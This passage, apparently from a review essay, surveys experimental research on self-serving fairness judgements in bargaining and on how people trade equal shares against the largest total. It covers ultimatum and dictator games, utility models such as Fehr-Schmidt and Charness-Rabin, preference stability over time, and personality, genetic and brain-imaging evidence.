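That link alone doesn't prove that biased judgements cause talks to fail, since stubborn people might both make extreme guesses and refuse to compromise. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a later experiment that addresses this problem. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, while others learned them only after reading it and making their estimates. The negotiation was otherwise the same. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people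 evaluate evidence selectively once they know which side they are on.

The researchers also tried to reduce the bias. Telling people about it did little, perhaps because they assumed it applied to the other side. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case reduced the failure rate from 35% to 4%.

Biased judgements can also delay the deals that people do reach. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), subjects bargained under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome were more biased.

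Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the problem, since field evidence shows similar biases among labour negotiators, lawyers and judges. Lawyers may be especially prone to them, because their job is to find the best arguments for one side.

### Teachers' pay in Pennsylvania

In pay talks in Pennsylvania, for example, teachers' unions and school boards often both appeal to the principle that teachers should earn about as much as those in comparable districts. They then argue about which districts are comparable.

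Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes how Babcock and Loewenstein wrote to teachers' union leaders and school board presidents across one state, asking each to list nearby districts comparable to their own. The two sides often gave different lists, and teachers in the districts that unions named earned on average about $700 a year more than those in the districts that boards named. Strikes were more common where the lists differed more. Where the union's list had an average salary at least $1,000 higher than the board's, a strike was about 49% more likely than where the averages matched.

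Interest clearly influenced which districts unions and boards chose as similar, because each side's list tended to favour that side. If the two sides had only made honest mistakes, those mistakes should have favoured unions about as often as boards.

It is harder to tell whether the respondents believed their own lists. A reply to a researcher's letter wouldn't change anyone's salary, so they had little to gain from exaggerating, but some may still have repeated the list they used in negotiations. The legal experiment makes sincere bias more plausible, because its subjects disagreed even when they could earn money by being accurate. But those subjects had known their roles for less than an hour, whereas a union leader may have spent years arguing for higher pay.

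The Pennsylvania evidence also can't show that either side preferred one principle to another. Both sides accepted comparability, perhaps because it was the usual way to argue about pay. A dispute about whether to use comparability at all, or whether to pay teachers by need or results, might have been quite different.

### Why people refuse low offers

Self-serving judgements explain how two sides can see different deals as fair, but not why anyone would rather have nothing than accept a deal they consider unfair. The ultimatum game is a simple way to study this, because the responder can only accept the proposer's offer or leave both players with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

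Isoni and colleagues report in their review that offers usually average between 40% and 50% of the sum, and that responders often reject offers below 20%. Responders might reject low offers because they dislike having less than the proposer, want to punish unkindness, or are following a social norm of equal division.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, ask how far moral concerns explain these rejections. They model a person whose utility has three parts:

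- The person's own payoff, with a weight of 1 − κ.
- A penalty of α for each unit by which they fall behind the other player. (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe call this spite, and the same term appears in standard models of inequity aversion.)
- The payoff that they would get if the other player followed the same strategy as they do, with a weight of κ. This represents the moral question "what if everyone did this?"

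Suppose $10 is at stake and utility rises linearly with money. A responder who accepts y dollars gets 10 − 2y dollars less than the proposer. If the responder wouldn't reject an offer they would make themselves, they accept when (1 − κ)y is at least α(10 − 2y), so the lowest acceptable offer is 10α/(1 − κ + 2α).

If α is zero, the rejection threshold is zero, so a person with only moral concerns accepts any offer. If α is 0.15 and κ is zero, the person rejects offers below about $1.15. Raising κ to 0.25 raises the threshold to about $1.43. In the model, only people who dislike being behind reject positive offers, and moral concerns make them more demanding.

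To estimate these weights, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used data from an experiment that Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger ran at Tilburg University. The 136 subjects, most of them students, made choices in both roles in 18 short games, including six simplified ultimatum games. Among the 96 subjects whose estimates fell within the chosen limits, α averaged 0.15 and κ averaged 0.25, but both varied a lot from person to person.

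They also sorted these subjects into three types and predicted how each would behave in an ultimatum game and in a dictator game, where one player simply decides how much to give the other:

| Share of subjects | Predicted gift in a dictator game | Predicted response to low ultimatum offers |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | nearly 40% | rejects very low offers |
| 33% | about 10% | accepts any offer |
| 38% | nothing | rejects very low offers |

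The first and last rows show that generous people and people who give nothing can both turn down a low offer, so a rejection on its own doesn't show that someone cares about fairness to others. Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues had found a similar pattern in actual choices in 2014, with people who gave either nothing or half the most likely to set high thresholds.

The result is limited, though, as an explanation of why talks fail. The thresholds in the table are predictions from other games, and they are very low. With €10 to divide, the generous type would reject offers below about 14 cents, and the ungenerous type would reject offers below about 31 cents. The average predicted threshold across individuals was about 3% of the sum, compared with about 33% in the 2014 data. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe suggest that rejections were less likely because the games were simplified and subjects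 chose for both roles. They treat the exercise as qualitative.

The finding that dislike of being behind drives rejection also depends on how the model defines morality. If everyone rejected the offers they themselves make, everyone would get nothing, so the moral term never favours refusal. But someone might refuse a low offer because they think people shouldn't submit to unfair treatment, a moral reason that the model omits. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe acknowledge that morality is more than universalising one's own conduct, and they leave out the desire to repay unkindness.

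*Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* gives one explanation for why proposers make offers that responders reject. It models ultimatum bargaining between people who have different alternatives to a deal and whose ideas of fairness lean towards whatever favours them. A proposer who knows about their own bias can allow for it and make an acceptable offer. Talks break down when the proposer is unaware of the bias and offers what seems fair to them, but the responder prefers no deal.

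### Honest disagreement and strategic claims

Some people argue for a rule because they believe in it, and would still argue for it if they switched sides. Others argue for whichever rule benefits their side. The legal experiment suggests that many people are somewhere in between. They believe what they say, but would have believed something else if they had been randomly assigned to the other side.

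The other party can't easily tell which kind of person they are dealing with, because people of every kind can make the same demand and give the same reasons. Incompatible demands don't prove that somebody is biased or lying. If the $20 player asks for 50 tickets and the $5 player asks for 80, their demands total 130, but each follows from a reasonable standard.

Neither a fair-looking offer nor holding out is reliable evidence of good faith. In ultimatum experiments where only the proposer knew the size of the sum, proposers tried to hide their greed by making offers that looked fair. Someone who would rather have nothing than an unfair deal will hold out, but so will a bluffer who expects the other side to give way first.

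This makes honesty costly. Suppose only party 1 knows whether there is £2 or £6 to share, and equal shares are the accepted standard. If party 2 always accepted £1 when party 1 said there was only £2, party 1 could say the same when there was £6 and keep £5. Party 2 has to refuse £1 at least 40% of the time so that the lie earns party 1, on average, no more than the £3 from an honest split. But party 2 then also refuses at least 40% of the honest £1 offers. In experiments on this kind of bargaining, talks failed more often when there was less to share.

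Party 1 faces a similar problem over contracts A and B if they would truly rather have nothing than accept (40, 120), because a selfish party 1 could claim the same to gain 10 points. If party 2 has met enough people who backed down at the last moment, party 2 can reasonably hold out for B, even against someone who means it.

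## How to measure whether a person favours equality or the total

Party 2 has no good way to tell a sincere believer in equal shares from a bluffer, but a researcher can choose options that make bluffing pointless. The usual tool is the dictator game with an anonymous recipient. The recipient can't refuse the division, so the decider gains nothing by pretending to have a principle.

The ordinary version still can't separate a preference for equality from a preference for the largest total, because the sum is fixed and a person who wanted only the largest total would be equally happy with every split. A 2022 meta-analysis cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found that people gave away about 30% on average, which shows that many people care about something besides their own earnings.

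The choices therefore have to vary in how many points the decider loses for each point the other person gains. For party 1, this ratio is one seventh in a move from contract A, (50, 50), to contract B, (40, 120). A person who cares about the total gives when the ratio is below 1 and keeps everything when it is above 1. A person who cares about equality gives in both cases, until the payoffs match.

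### Two utility functions

Economists usually write these motives as a formula that turns two payoffs into one person's utility. Let x be the person's own payoff and y the other person's. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed

U = x − α × (points behind) − β × (points ahead).

"Points behind" is y − x if the other person has more, and zero otherwise. "Points ahead" is x − y if the person has more, and zero otherwise. So α measures how much someone minds having less, and β how much they mind having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. A person with a β of 0.5 who is ahead doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other person. At a β of 1 they would throw a dollar away to shrink their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible.

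Under this formula, contract A is worth 50 to party 1 and contract B is worth 40 − 80α. Party 1 prefers A even if α is zero, and any dislike of being behind strengthens that preference, so no value of α that Fehr and Schmidt allow makes party 1 choose B. Party 1 would choose B only if α were below −1/8, which would mean valuing the other person's gains even while behind.

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), use a weighted average instead:

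U = (1 − w)x + wy.

The weight w on the other person's payoff is ρ when the decider is ahead and σ when the decider is behind. Party 1 is behind under B, so party 1 values B at 40 + 80σ and switches from A to B once σ exceeds 1/8. If the other person has behaved unfairly, w falls by θ, so σ has to exceed 1/8 + θ before party 1 switches.

Apart from θ, this is the same formula with ρ in place of β and σ in place of −α. The dispute is about the sign of σ, which is negative under inequity aversion. Charness and Rabin favour what they call social-welfare preferences, in which σ is positive but smaller than ρ. People with these preferences want everybody to have more, and care most about whoever has least.

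Contract A is worth 50 to everyone in the table below, so a person chooses B when its value is above 50.

| What the person cares about | ρ | σ | Value of B to party 1 | Value of B to party 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 0 | 0 | 40 | 120 |
| Largest total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80 | 80 |
| Largest minimum payoff | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Smaller gaps (α = 0.5, β = 0.25) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 100 |

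Party 1 picks A in three of the four rows, for three different reasons, and Party 2 picks B in three of the four, also for different reasons. One choice in one role is therefore weak evidence of a person's motive, which is why the experiments below use many choices.

### Choices without bargaining

Charness and Rabin ran 29 short games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In one, the decider chose between (400, 400) and (375, 750), with the decider's payoff first. The unequal option cost the decider 25 and gave the other person 350 more. In Barcelona 48% of deciders took it, and in Berkeley 50% did. Inequity aversion can't explain their choice, since they lowered their own payoff and ended up with less than the other person.

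In a related experiment, which Charness and Rabin also report, Gary Charness and Brit Grosskopf gave 108 people two choices in which they could give up 25 pesetas to change what another person received. When the choice was between 625 pesetas each and 600 for themselves with 1200 for the other person, 67% gave up the 25 pesetas so that the other person would get 575 more. When the choice was between 625 for themselves with 1200 for the other person and 600 each, only 12% gave up the 25 pesetas to bring the other person down to their level.

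More people choose equality when it costs them nothing: 31% chose (400, 400) over (400, 750). But none of 36 deciders chose (0, 0) over (200, 800), although anyone with an α above one third should have. People often reject divisions like this in ultimatum games, so retaliation might explain those rejections better than a dislike of inequality does. The evidence for retaliation is limited, however, because only 9% to 12% of deciders chose (0, 0) even when the other player had brought about the same choice by turning down an equal split.

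Equality matters a good deal when the decider starts ahead. In two of the games, the decider could give up 100 points so that the other person got 400 more, which raised the total by 300. When this turned (700, 200) into (600, 600), 73% did it. When it turned (600, 300) into (500, 700), 33% did. (Berkeley students played the version with the equal outcome and Barcelona students the other, so part of the difference could come from the place.)

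Fitting the formula to all the deciders together gives a ρ of about 0.42 and a σ of about zero. A person with those weights would choose A as party 1 and B as party 2. But the average σ describes individuals poorly, because about half of the deciders paid to help someone who was already going to be as well off as they were.

Deciders were also much less generous after a slight. In some games the other player first turned down (550, 550), leaving the decider to choose between (400, 400) and (375, 750). The share who chose the generous option, (375, 750), fell from 48% to 7% in Barcelona and from 50% to 18% in Berkeley. Someone who favours the total in a dictator game may therefore insist on equal shares in a negotiation if they think the other side has been greedy.

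The two-person games leave another ambiguity, because someone who gives up a little to help another person may care about the total or about whoever has least. Charness and Rabin separated the two motives by asking a third person to choose payoffs for two others. The chooser's own payoff was fixed, and the chooser did not know what it was. Of 24 choosers, 54% preferred (750, 375) to (400, 400). Of another 22, only 18% preferred (1200, 0) to (400, 400), although (1200, 0) raises the total by more than (750, 375) does. The groups were small, but the result suggests that most people do not simply add up payoffs.

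### Varying the price of giving

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) systematically varied the price of giving. They asked 176 students from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and a recipient. Most students made eight of these decisions, and the last group made eleven. Each token was worth one to four points, at 10 cents a point, and its value to the decider often differed from its value to the recipient.

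Two of the problems, each with 40 tokens, show how this works. The payoffs are in points, with the decider's first.

| Decider | Tokens worth 1 to the decider, 3 to the other | Tokens worth 3 to the decider, 1 to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | (40, 0) | (120, 0) |
| Equalising | (30, 30) | (30, 30) |
| Total-maximising | (0, 120) | (120, 0) |

When giving gets more expensive, the equaliser has to pass 30 tokens instead of 10 to keep the payoffs level, while the total-maximiser goes from passing all 40 to passing none. Because they react in opposite ways, varying the price distinguishes the two. Testing a single price isn't enough, since a total-maximiser looks selfish whenever giving is expensive.

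Eleven subjects maximised the total on every problem where the token values differed. When a token was worth the same to both people, six of the eleven kept everything, so they would have looked perfectly selfish in an ordinary dictator game.

Andreoni and Miller first checked whether each subject's choices could come from a single consistent ranking of payoffs. Only three subjects departed from such a ranking by more than a trivial amount, whereas about 78% of people choosing at random on the eight problems would have been inconsistent. The students were evidently applying some standard, at least during the session.

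To describe people who fell between the pure types, they used a function with two parameters:

U = (a·xᵏ + (1 − a)·yᵏ)^(1/k).

Here a is the weight on one's own payoff, and k sets the trade-off between equality and the total. Suppose a is one half. If k is 1, the formula ranks outcomes by their total. As k approaches zero, it ranks them by the product of the payoffs, like the Nash solution with a disagreement point of (0, 0). As k becomes very negative, only the smaller payoff counts. Contract A is always worth 50, while B is worth 80 at k = 1, about 69 near zero, 60 at −1 and 49.8 at −3. So a person who weighs both parties equally chooses A only if their k is about −3 or lower.

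Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, had 76 Berkeley undergraduates make 50 choices each so that they could fit the formula to each person separately. The students chose by clicking on a graph of the possible payoffs, with a new randomly drawn price each time.

| | Andreoni and Miller: exact match | Andreoni and Miller: nearest type | Fisman and colleagues: clear match |
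|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 23% | 47% | 26% |
| Equalising | 14% | 30% | 3% |
| Total-maximising | 6% | 22% | 3% |

In both experiments, about a quarter of the subjects were purely selfish. Pure equalisers and pure total-maximisers were much rarer in the longer experiment, which had only two of each. Following a formula strictly is harder over 50 varied choices than over eight, so the short experiment may have made people look more principled than they are. Fisman and colleagues found that preferences varied widely between individuals, but that a significant majority leaned towards raising the total over reducing differences. Andreoni and Miller's nearest-type figures instead lean towards reducing differences.

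Those figures need care, because a subject can be quite far from even the nearest type. The subjects whom Andreoni and Miller classed as closest to the equalisers, but not as exact matches, had a fitted a of 0.65 and k of −0.35. With those values, party 1 values contract B at about 56 and so prefers it to A. This is an extrapolation, because the price in A and B is lower than any in the experiment, but it suggests that many of the 30% would accept inequality if it cost them little and helped the other person a lot.

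Andreoni and Miller also tested directly whether people would pay to avoid getting less than someone else. They fixed the token division for 34 subjects and let them set the value of every token between 0 and 10 cents. In one problem the subject held 10 tokens and the other person 130, so at 10 cents a token the subject would get $1 and the other person $13. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that anyone with an α above 1/12 would set the value to zero. Seven subjects lowered it, to 5 cents on average, and only one subject chose zero on any of these problems. Some people mind getting less, but the straight-line formula overstates how much they will give up to avoid it.

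A more basic limitation concerns people who keep all the money. Their a is 1, so k has no effect on their choices, and no amount of data on their own giving can show whether they prefer equality or the total. They may still have a firm view about how other people should share. The version that Fisman and colleagues published in 2007 adds a three-person experiment that separates trade-offs between oneself and others from trade-offs between two other people.

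### The dispute over economics students

Engelmann and Strobel (2004) compared the explanations directly in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, using one-shot choices among distributions. They concluded that concern for the total, concern for the worst-off and selfishness could together account for most of the data. Fehr and Schmidt's theory did better than a rival theory of inequity aversion, but apparently because it often predicted the choice that helped the worst-off.

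A move from (40, 120) to (45, 100) both raises the lower payoff and narrows the gap, so a person could favour it for either reason. Only levelling down, such as a move from (40, 120) to (40, 60), can show that someone objects to the gap itself.

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, objected that Engelmann and Strobel's participants were undergraduates in economics and business administration, who had chosen that field and had learned in their first semester that a larger total is desirable. Fehr and colleagues found a much weaker preference for the total among non-economists. *The Role of Equality, Efficiency, and Rawlsian Motives in Social Preferences*, another 2005 working paper co-written by Schmidt, makes the same objection and reports that students in other fields, adult academics and senior citizens all valued equality much more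 highly than the total.

The objection appeared as a journal comment in 2006, and Engelmann and Strobel published a reply. It seriously challenges any estimate of how common total-maximisers are. It is weaker against the claim about the worst-off, because non-economists who prefer equal outcomes may either dislike the gap or want to help the person with least.

The same worry applies to other experiments. Andreoni and Miller recruited from economics courses, and most of Charness and Rabin's Barcelona participants studied economics or business. Their Berkeley participants came from a wider range of subjects, yet almost the same share in both cities chose (375, 750) over (400, 400). The samples were small, with 48 deciders in one city and 32 in the other, so the comparison could miss a moderate difference. But it provides no evidence that only economics students will give up some of their own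 payoff for a larger total.

### The social value orientation slider

Psychologists study similar motives under the name social value orientation, the weight a person gives to someone else's outcomes alongside their own. In 2011 Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf published a slider measure of it. Respondents see a range of paired payoffs for themselves and an anonymous partner, and pick the pair they like best. In the paid version, their choices determine what both people receive.

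UBC Sauder's *Social Value Orientation (SVO) Slider* describes primary items that measure whether a person is altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive. It also describes secondary items that measure whether the person wants to maximise the joint payoff or reduce inequality.

A slider can distinguish an equaliser from a total-maximiser only if the equal split and the largest total are at different points. Suppose a slider runs in a straight line from (100, 40) to (80, 80), with the respondent's payoff first. A selfish person chooses (100, 40). An equaliser chooses (80, 80), and so does a total-maximiser, because the total rises from 140 to 160 along the line. Both therefore look prosocial. If the line is extended to (70, 100), where the total is 170, the total-maximiser chooses the new end, while the equaliser still chooses (80, 80).

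Ackermann, Fleiss and Murphy (2013) treat maximising the sum and minimising the difference as two kinds of prosociality. A study that reports only the primary score doesn't separate them, so the people it calls "prosocial" aren't necessarily egalitarian. The longer slider still can't distinguish a person who dislikes inequality from one who wants to help the worst-off. Moving past (80, 80) both creates a gap and reduces the smaller payoff, so both people stop there.

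UBC Sauder lists a test-retest reliability of 0.915 for the slider, where 1 would mean that scores on two occasions correlated perfectly. That is high for a short questionnaire. But the figure is for the scale as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether a person's choice between equality and the total reflects a lasting disposition. That choice could be less stable than their overall concern for others.

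### One person, different labels

The money experiments consistently show that a sizeable minority of people are purely selfish, that few will pay to reduce an innocent stranger's earnings, and that the rest differ a great deal. Fehr and Charness (2024), who took opposite sides in earlier work on inequity aversion, write that a large literature documents the existence of social preferences. There is less agreement on how to classify individuals.

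Someone who only wants the smaller payoff to be as large as possible always equalises on Andreoni and Miller's problems, because giving either party more means giving the other less. A strongly inequity-averse person makes the same choices. Charness and Rabin would instead put the first person close to the social-welfare type, since that person would never reduce anyone's payoff unless somebody gained. A choice between (400, 400) and (400, 750) can help to separate the motives. The inequity-averse person strictly prefers (400, 400), while the person who cares only about the smaller payoff is indifferent and could choose either.

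Mild inequity aversion can also look like selfishness. Suppose a person has a β of 0.4 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. When a token is worth one point to each person, passing it costs the giver one point and narrows their lead by two, which is worth only 0.8 to them, so they keep it. When the token is worth three points to the other person, passing it narrows the lead by four, which is worth 1.6, so they give until the payoffs match. On Andreoni and Miller's eight standard problems, this person keeps everything in five and equalises in three. The nearest pure type is selfish, even though all the person's choices follow from a formula for inequity aversion.

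Results also depend on whether the money is real. Besides running paid games, Charness and Rabin asked Barcelona students how they would act in hypothetical ones, and some of those answers suggested more aversion to inequality than the paid choices did. A person could sincerely call themselves an egalitarian in a survey but still take the unequal option when the payoffs are real.

The options a person is offered can also change how they are classified. In a 2007 experiment by John List, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both players started with $5 and the dictator received another $5 to keep or share. When dictators could only give, 71% gave something. When they could also take up to $5 from the other person, 10% gave something, and on average they took $2.48. Standard dictator games, including those with varying prices, don't let dictators take money the other person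 already has, so some people who gave a little in those games might have taken a small amount if allowed.

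## Does the preference come from temperament?

People who divide money between themselves and a stranger differ widely in how much of the total they will give up for equality, but a single session can't show why. Someone who picks contract A, (50, 50), over contract B, (40, 120), on a Tuesday afternoon may be a lifelong egalitarian, or may have just read an article about executive pay. If the preference comes from a moral temperament, it should pass five tests:

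1. People give similar answers months or years later.
2. People who favour equality in one task also favour it in others.
3. A person favours the same rule as party 1, as party 2 and as an outsider.
4. The preference goes with personality traits, or genes account for some of the differences between people.
5. Training, social position and culture don't explain it.

Much of the research measures either generosity or willingness to split a fixed sum evenly, and we can't infer from either whether a person would choose A or B. The few studies that vary the total therefore deserve the most weight.

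### The same people three years later

Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues (2023), in *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016*, measured the same people's preferences in 2013 and 2016. Their method separates how much weight people put on their own payoff from how they trade off equality against the total. Individual preferences in 2013 strongly predicted those in 2016, but people whose household income rose became more self-interested, and those who voted for the Democratic presidential candidate in both 2012 and 2016 came to put more weight on equality.

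Three years is long enough to rule out a passing mood, and most people will have forgotten their earlier answers. This is the best single piece of evidence for a lasting disposition because it follows the same people over time and concerns the trade-off between equal shares and the largest total.

A Swiss study looks like further support but shows less. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, tested 1,731 adults, 467 of them in both 2017 and 2020. Each task offered seven divisions between the participant and a stranger. In one, the options ran from (850, 550) to (650, 950), with (750, 750) in the middle. In other tasks, participants could pay to reduce the stranger's payoff. An algorithm then sorted people into groups by their choices. For the 467 people tested twice, the groups had these shares:

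| Group | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse | 48% | 45% |
| Altruistic | 42% | 39% |
| Predominantly selfish | 10% | 16% |

The share of people in each group can stay the same even if individuals change groups. If everyone had drawn a new group at random in 2020, with the 2020 shares as the probabilities, the table would look the same, but only about 40% of people would have stayed in their group.

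The groups also don't separate people who prefer equality from people who prefer the largest total, and no group of total-maximisers emerged. Both of the larger groups tended to equalise payoffs when that meant giving something up to help the stranger, but they differed in whether they would give something up to reduce the stranger's payoff to match their own. The altruists' typical choices made the smaller payoff as large as possible.

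Such people seem to be rare in the United States too. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016), in *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, found only 2 among 1,002 Americans who maximised the total however unequal the result, and 85 who equalised at every price. About 58% leaned towards equality and the rest towards the total. So the preference is fairly stable over three years, but it is mostly a leaning in one direction, and few people follow either rule without exception.

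### From one task to another

Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with a large Danish sample over more than a year. They measured how people divided money, then watched the same people in a trust game and a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. How people divided money predicted their behaviour in both games better than any of 21 other characteristics. People who were kind to someone with less were more trustworthy and contributed more.

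That is good evidence of a lasting disposition to be kind. But kindness to someone with less usually fits both the equal-shares rule and the largest-total rule. For example, changing (120, 40) to (100, 100) closes the gap and raises the total from 160 to 200.

The Swiss experiment tested this more rigorously, though within a single type of task. Fehr and colleagues estimated each group's preferences from 12 tasks and predicted its members' choices in new ones, where no option gave equal payoffs. Someone who had always picked the equal division in the middle of the menu now had to choose an option at one end to keep the payoff gap small. The predictions were exactly right for 67% to 73% of choices, compared with about 14% for a random guess among seven options. A machine-learning model trained on the same 12 tasks, without any theory of what people wanted, was right for 28% to 33%. People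 apparently applied a standard to new cases and were not just repeating a habit of clicking on the middle option.

Choices outside the laboratory are more informative. In 2015 Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and Daniel Markovits published a study of students at Yale Law School, in which a few dozen choices about small sums helped to predict what kind of job the students took. Equality-minded students were more likely to be working at nonprofit organisations, according to the part of the abstract reprinted in MindBlog's *The wealthy are different from you and me* (2015). Fisman and colleagues add that students who favoured the total more often went into corporate law.

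*Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (Zoh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 study in which Kameda and colleagues compared how people divided resources among others with how they gambled for themselves. People who were more concerned for the worst-off also tended to avoid the worst outcome in their own gambles. Some people who look egalitarian may therefore just be cautious, treating positions in society as possible outcomes of a lottery, much as Harsanyi's impartial observer does. Such caution can be lifelong and consistent across tasks without being a moral view about equality.

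So the preference is fairly consistent across tasks. It is harder to say how much of that consistency comes from people's views on equal shares and the largest total, and how much comes from general kindness or dislike of risk.

### Changing sides

In a dictator experiment the decider always controls the money, so these studies can't show whether someone who chooses equal shares as party 1 would still do so as party 2. When the lawsuit experiment assigned roles randomly, plaintiffs' sincere estimates of a fair settlement were higher than defendants', which suggests that people's views of fairness may depend on their role.

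An average shift like this doesn't rule out an effect of temperament, though. Suppose we score two people from 0 to 10 on how strongly they favour equal shares. Ann scores 8 as party 1 and 5 as party 2, while Ben scores 5 and 2. Both move 3 points towards their own interest, but Ann favours equal shares more than Ben does in either role. To find this pattern, researchers have to test the same people in both roles, and each subject in the lawsuit experiment had only one.

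In an experiment by Zoh and colleagues, 68 people with no stake in the outcome repeatedly decided who would undergo a painful cold test. They could give one person a long exposure, or give three or four people shorter exposures that added up to at least as much time. On average, participants spared the single person in 59% of choices, and accepted about 68 seconds more pain in total to do so. The percentage varied between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, far more than chance would produce over so many trials. Self-interest therefore can't be the whole explanation for why people disagree.

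Temperament is clearly part of the explanation. But nothing here shows that a typical person keeps the same preference after switching sides, so the temperament claim remains unproven on this point.

### Personality and genes

In an article for The Conversation, Andrejević and colleagues (2021) describe their study linking moral judgements to personality. Participants rated how good or bad it was for someone to share $10 in various ways. The researchers used the ratings to score how much each participant cared about several fairness norms, then compared the scores with a personality questionnaire. More agreeable people judged selfish sharing more harshly.

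But the sum was always $10, so no division had a larger total than another, and the study can't show whether agreeable people prefer equal shares to the largest total. It compared equality with equity, which here means giving more to people in need, and with indirect reciprocity, which means rewarding people who have helped others. Conscientious, open and extraverted people also judged more harshly. The researchers wonder whether the conscientious participants were more diligent when rating, which would have little to do with their idea of fairness.

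*Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* has the same limitation. It links agreeableness to equal splits of a fixed sum, and traces the link mainly to politeness. Politeness could favour either contract, since a polite party 2 might offer A and a polite party 1 might accept B.

Researchers use twin studies to test whether genes contribute to the preference. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half, so greater similarity between identical twins points to a genetic influence. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins' choices correlate at 0.40 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, genes account for about 30% of the variation.

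In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015) asked twins how much they would contribute to a group, depending on what the others gave. The heritability estimates were relatively small, but larger when the others had contributed more. What this might mean for the choice between equality and the total can be seen in a game where four people hold 10 points each, and every point contributed is doubled and shared equally among all four.

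- If the other three contribute everything, your contribution raises the total and brings everyone to 20 points. Both an egalitarian and a total-maximiser would contribute.
- If the others contribute nothing, your contribution of 10 raises the total from 40 to 50, but leaves you with 5 points and each of them with 15. A total-maximiser would contribute and an egalitarian would not.

Heritability was higher where equal shares and the largest total lead to the same choice. Genes may affect how willing people are to cooperate at all, without affecting which of the two rules they prefer.

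The ultimatum game is closer to the question, because a responder who rejects (80, 20) gives up the whole total and leaves both players with an equal payoff of zero. In *Dopamine D4 Receptor Gene Associated with Fairness Preference in Ultimatum Game*, Zhong, Israel and colleagues (2010) cite a twin study that found responders' behaviour heritable, and report a link between that behaviour and the D4 receptor gene. But people also reject low offers out of anger, so the heritable trait may be anger rather than a preference for equal shares.

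Links with single genes need extra caution. *No Association between Oxytocin Receptor (OXTR) Gene Polymorphisms and Experimentally Elicited Social Preferences* reports a test of nine variants of a different gene in 684 Swedish twins. None was significantly linked to behaviour in a dictator game or a trust game, and the strongest result from previous research did not replicate.

Personality and genes probably have some influence on how people share, but whether they affect the choice between equal shares and the largest total is still an open question.

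### What the brain scans add

People sometimes take brain imaging as evidence of something deeper than a stated opinion. Hsu, Anen and Quartz (2008), in *The Right and the Good*, scanned volunteers while they decided which children in an orphanage would lose donated meals. The experiment set equality against the total number of meals the children kept.

Each of the 18 trials involved three children with 24 meals each. In one trial, participants could take 23 meals from one child or 13 from each of the other two. The first option left the children with 1, 24 and 24 meals (49 in total), and the second left them with 24, 11 and 11 (46 in total). Only 46% chose the second, more equal option, although the first left one child with a single meal. When the second option instead took 21 meals from one of the two children and 5 from the other, 38% chose it.

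Hsu and colleagues fitted a formula to each of the 26 participants:

U = total meals − α × Gini coefficient.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated α for the whole group was about 7, so moving from perfect equality to extreme inequality counted about as much as losing 7 meals. In every trial, the more equal option also protected the child who would lose most, so α could equally well measure concern for the worst-off.

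People's α correlated negatively with how strongly their insula, a brain region involved in emotion, responded to differences in inequality (−0.36 on the left side and −0.41 on the right). The p-values of 0.044 and 0.023 match one-sided tests on the 24 people with usable scans. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09 for the left side, which is weak evidence.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the preference comes from temperament. Any difference in what people choose must correspond to some difference in their brains, even if a persuasive article changed their preferences an hour ago. The researchers scanned each person in a single experiment, so the results can't separate lasting preferences from temporary ones.

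### Training, class, politics and country

The Yale results also bear on whether the preference comes from education instead, since law students have had an unusual one. Compared with a broad sample of Americans, they gave more weight to their own payoff and were substantially more focused on the total. The design follows an idea that Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill* traces to the economist Arthur Okun: redistribution is like carrying water in a leaky bucket, and people differ in how much leakage they will accept.

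Markovits thinks the cause is "an eliteness effect" rather than law school, as he told the Yale Daily News for its article *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*. The results held for Berkeley undergraduates and for people with a graduate degree who earned over $100,000 a year.

This could mean that being in the elite makes people care more about the total, or that people who already care about it are more likely to enter the elite. To find out which, researchers would have to measure people before and after their education, or assign students to courses at random. Wealth alone is an unlikely cause, because among the 1,002 Americans, younger and poorer people leaned more towards the total. That also counts against the simple explanation that poorer people favour equality because they expect to gain from redistribution.

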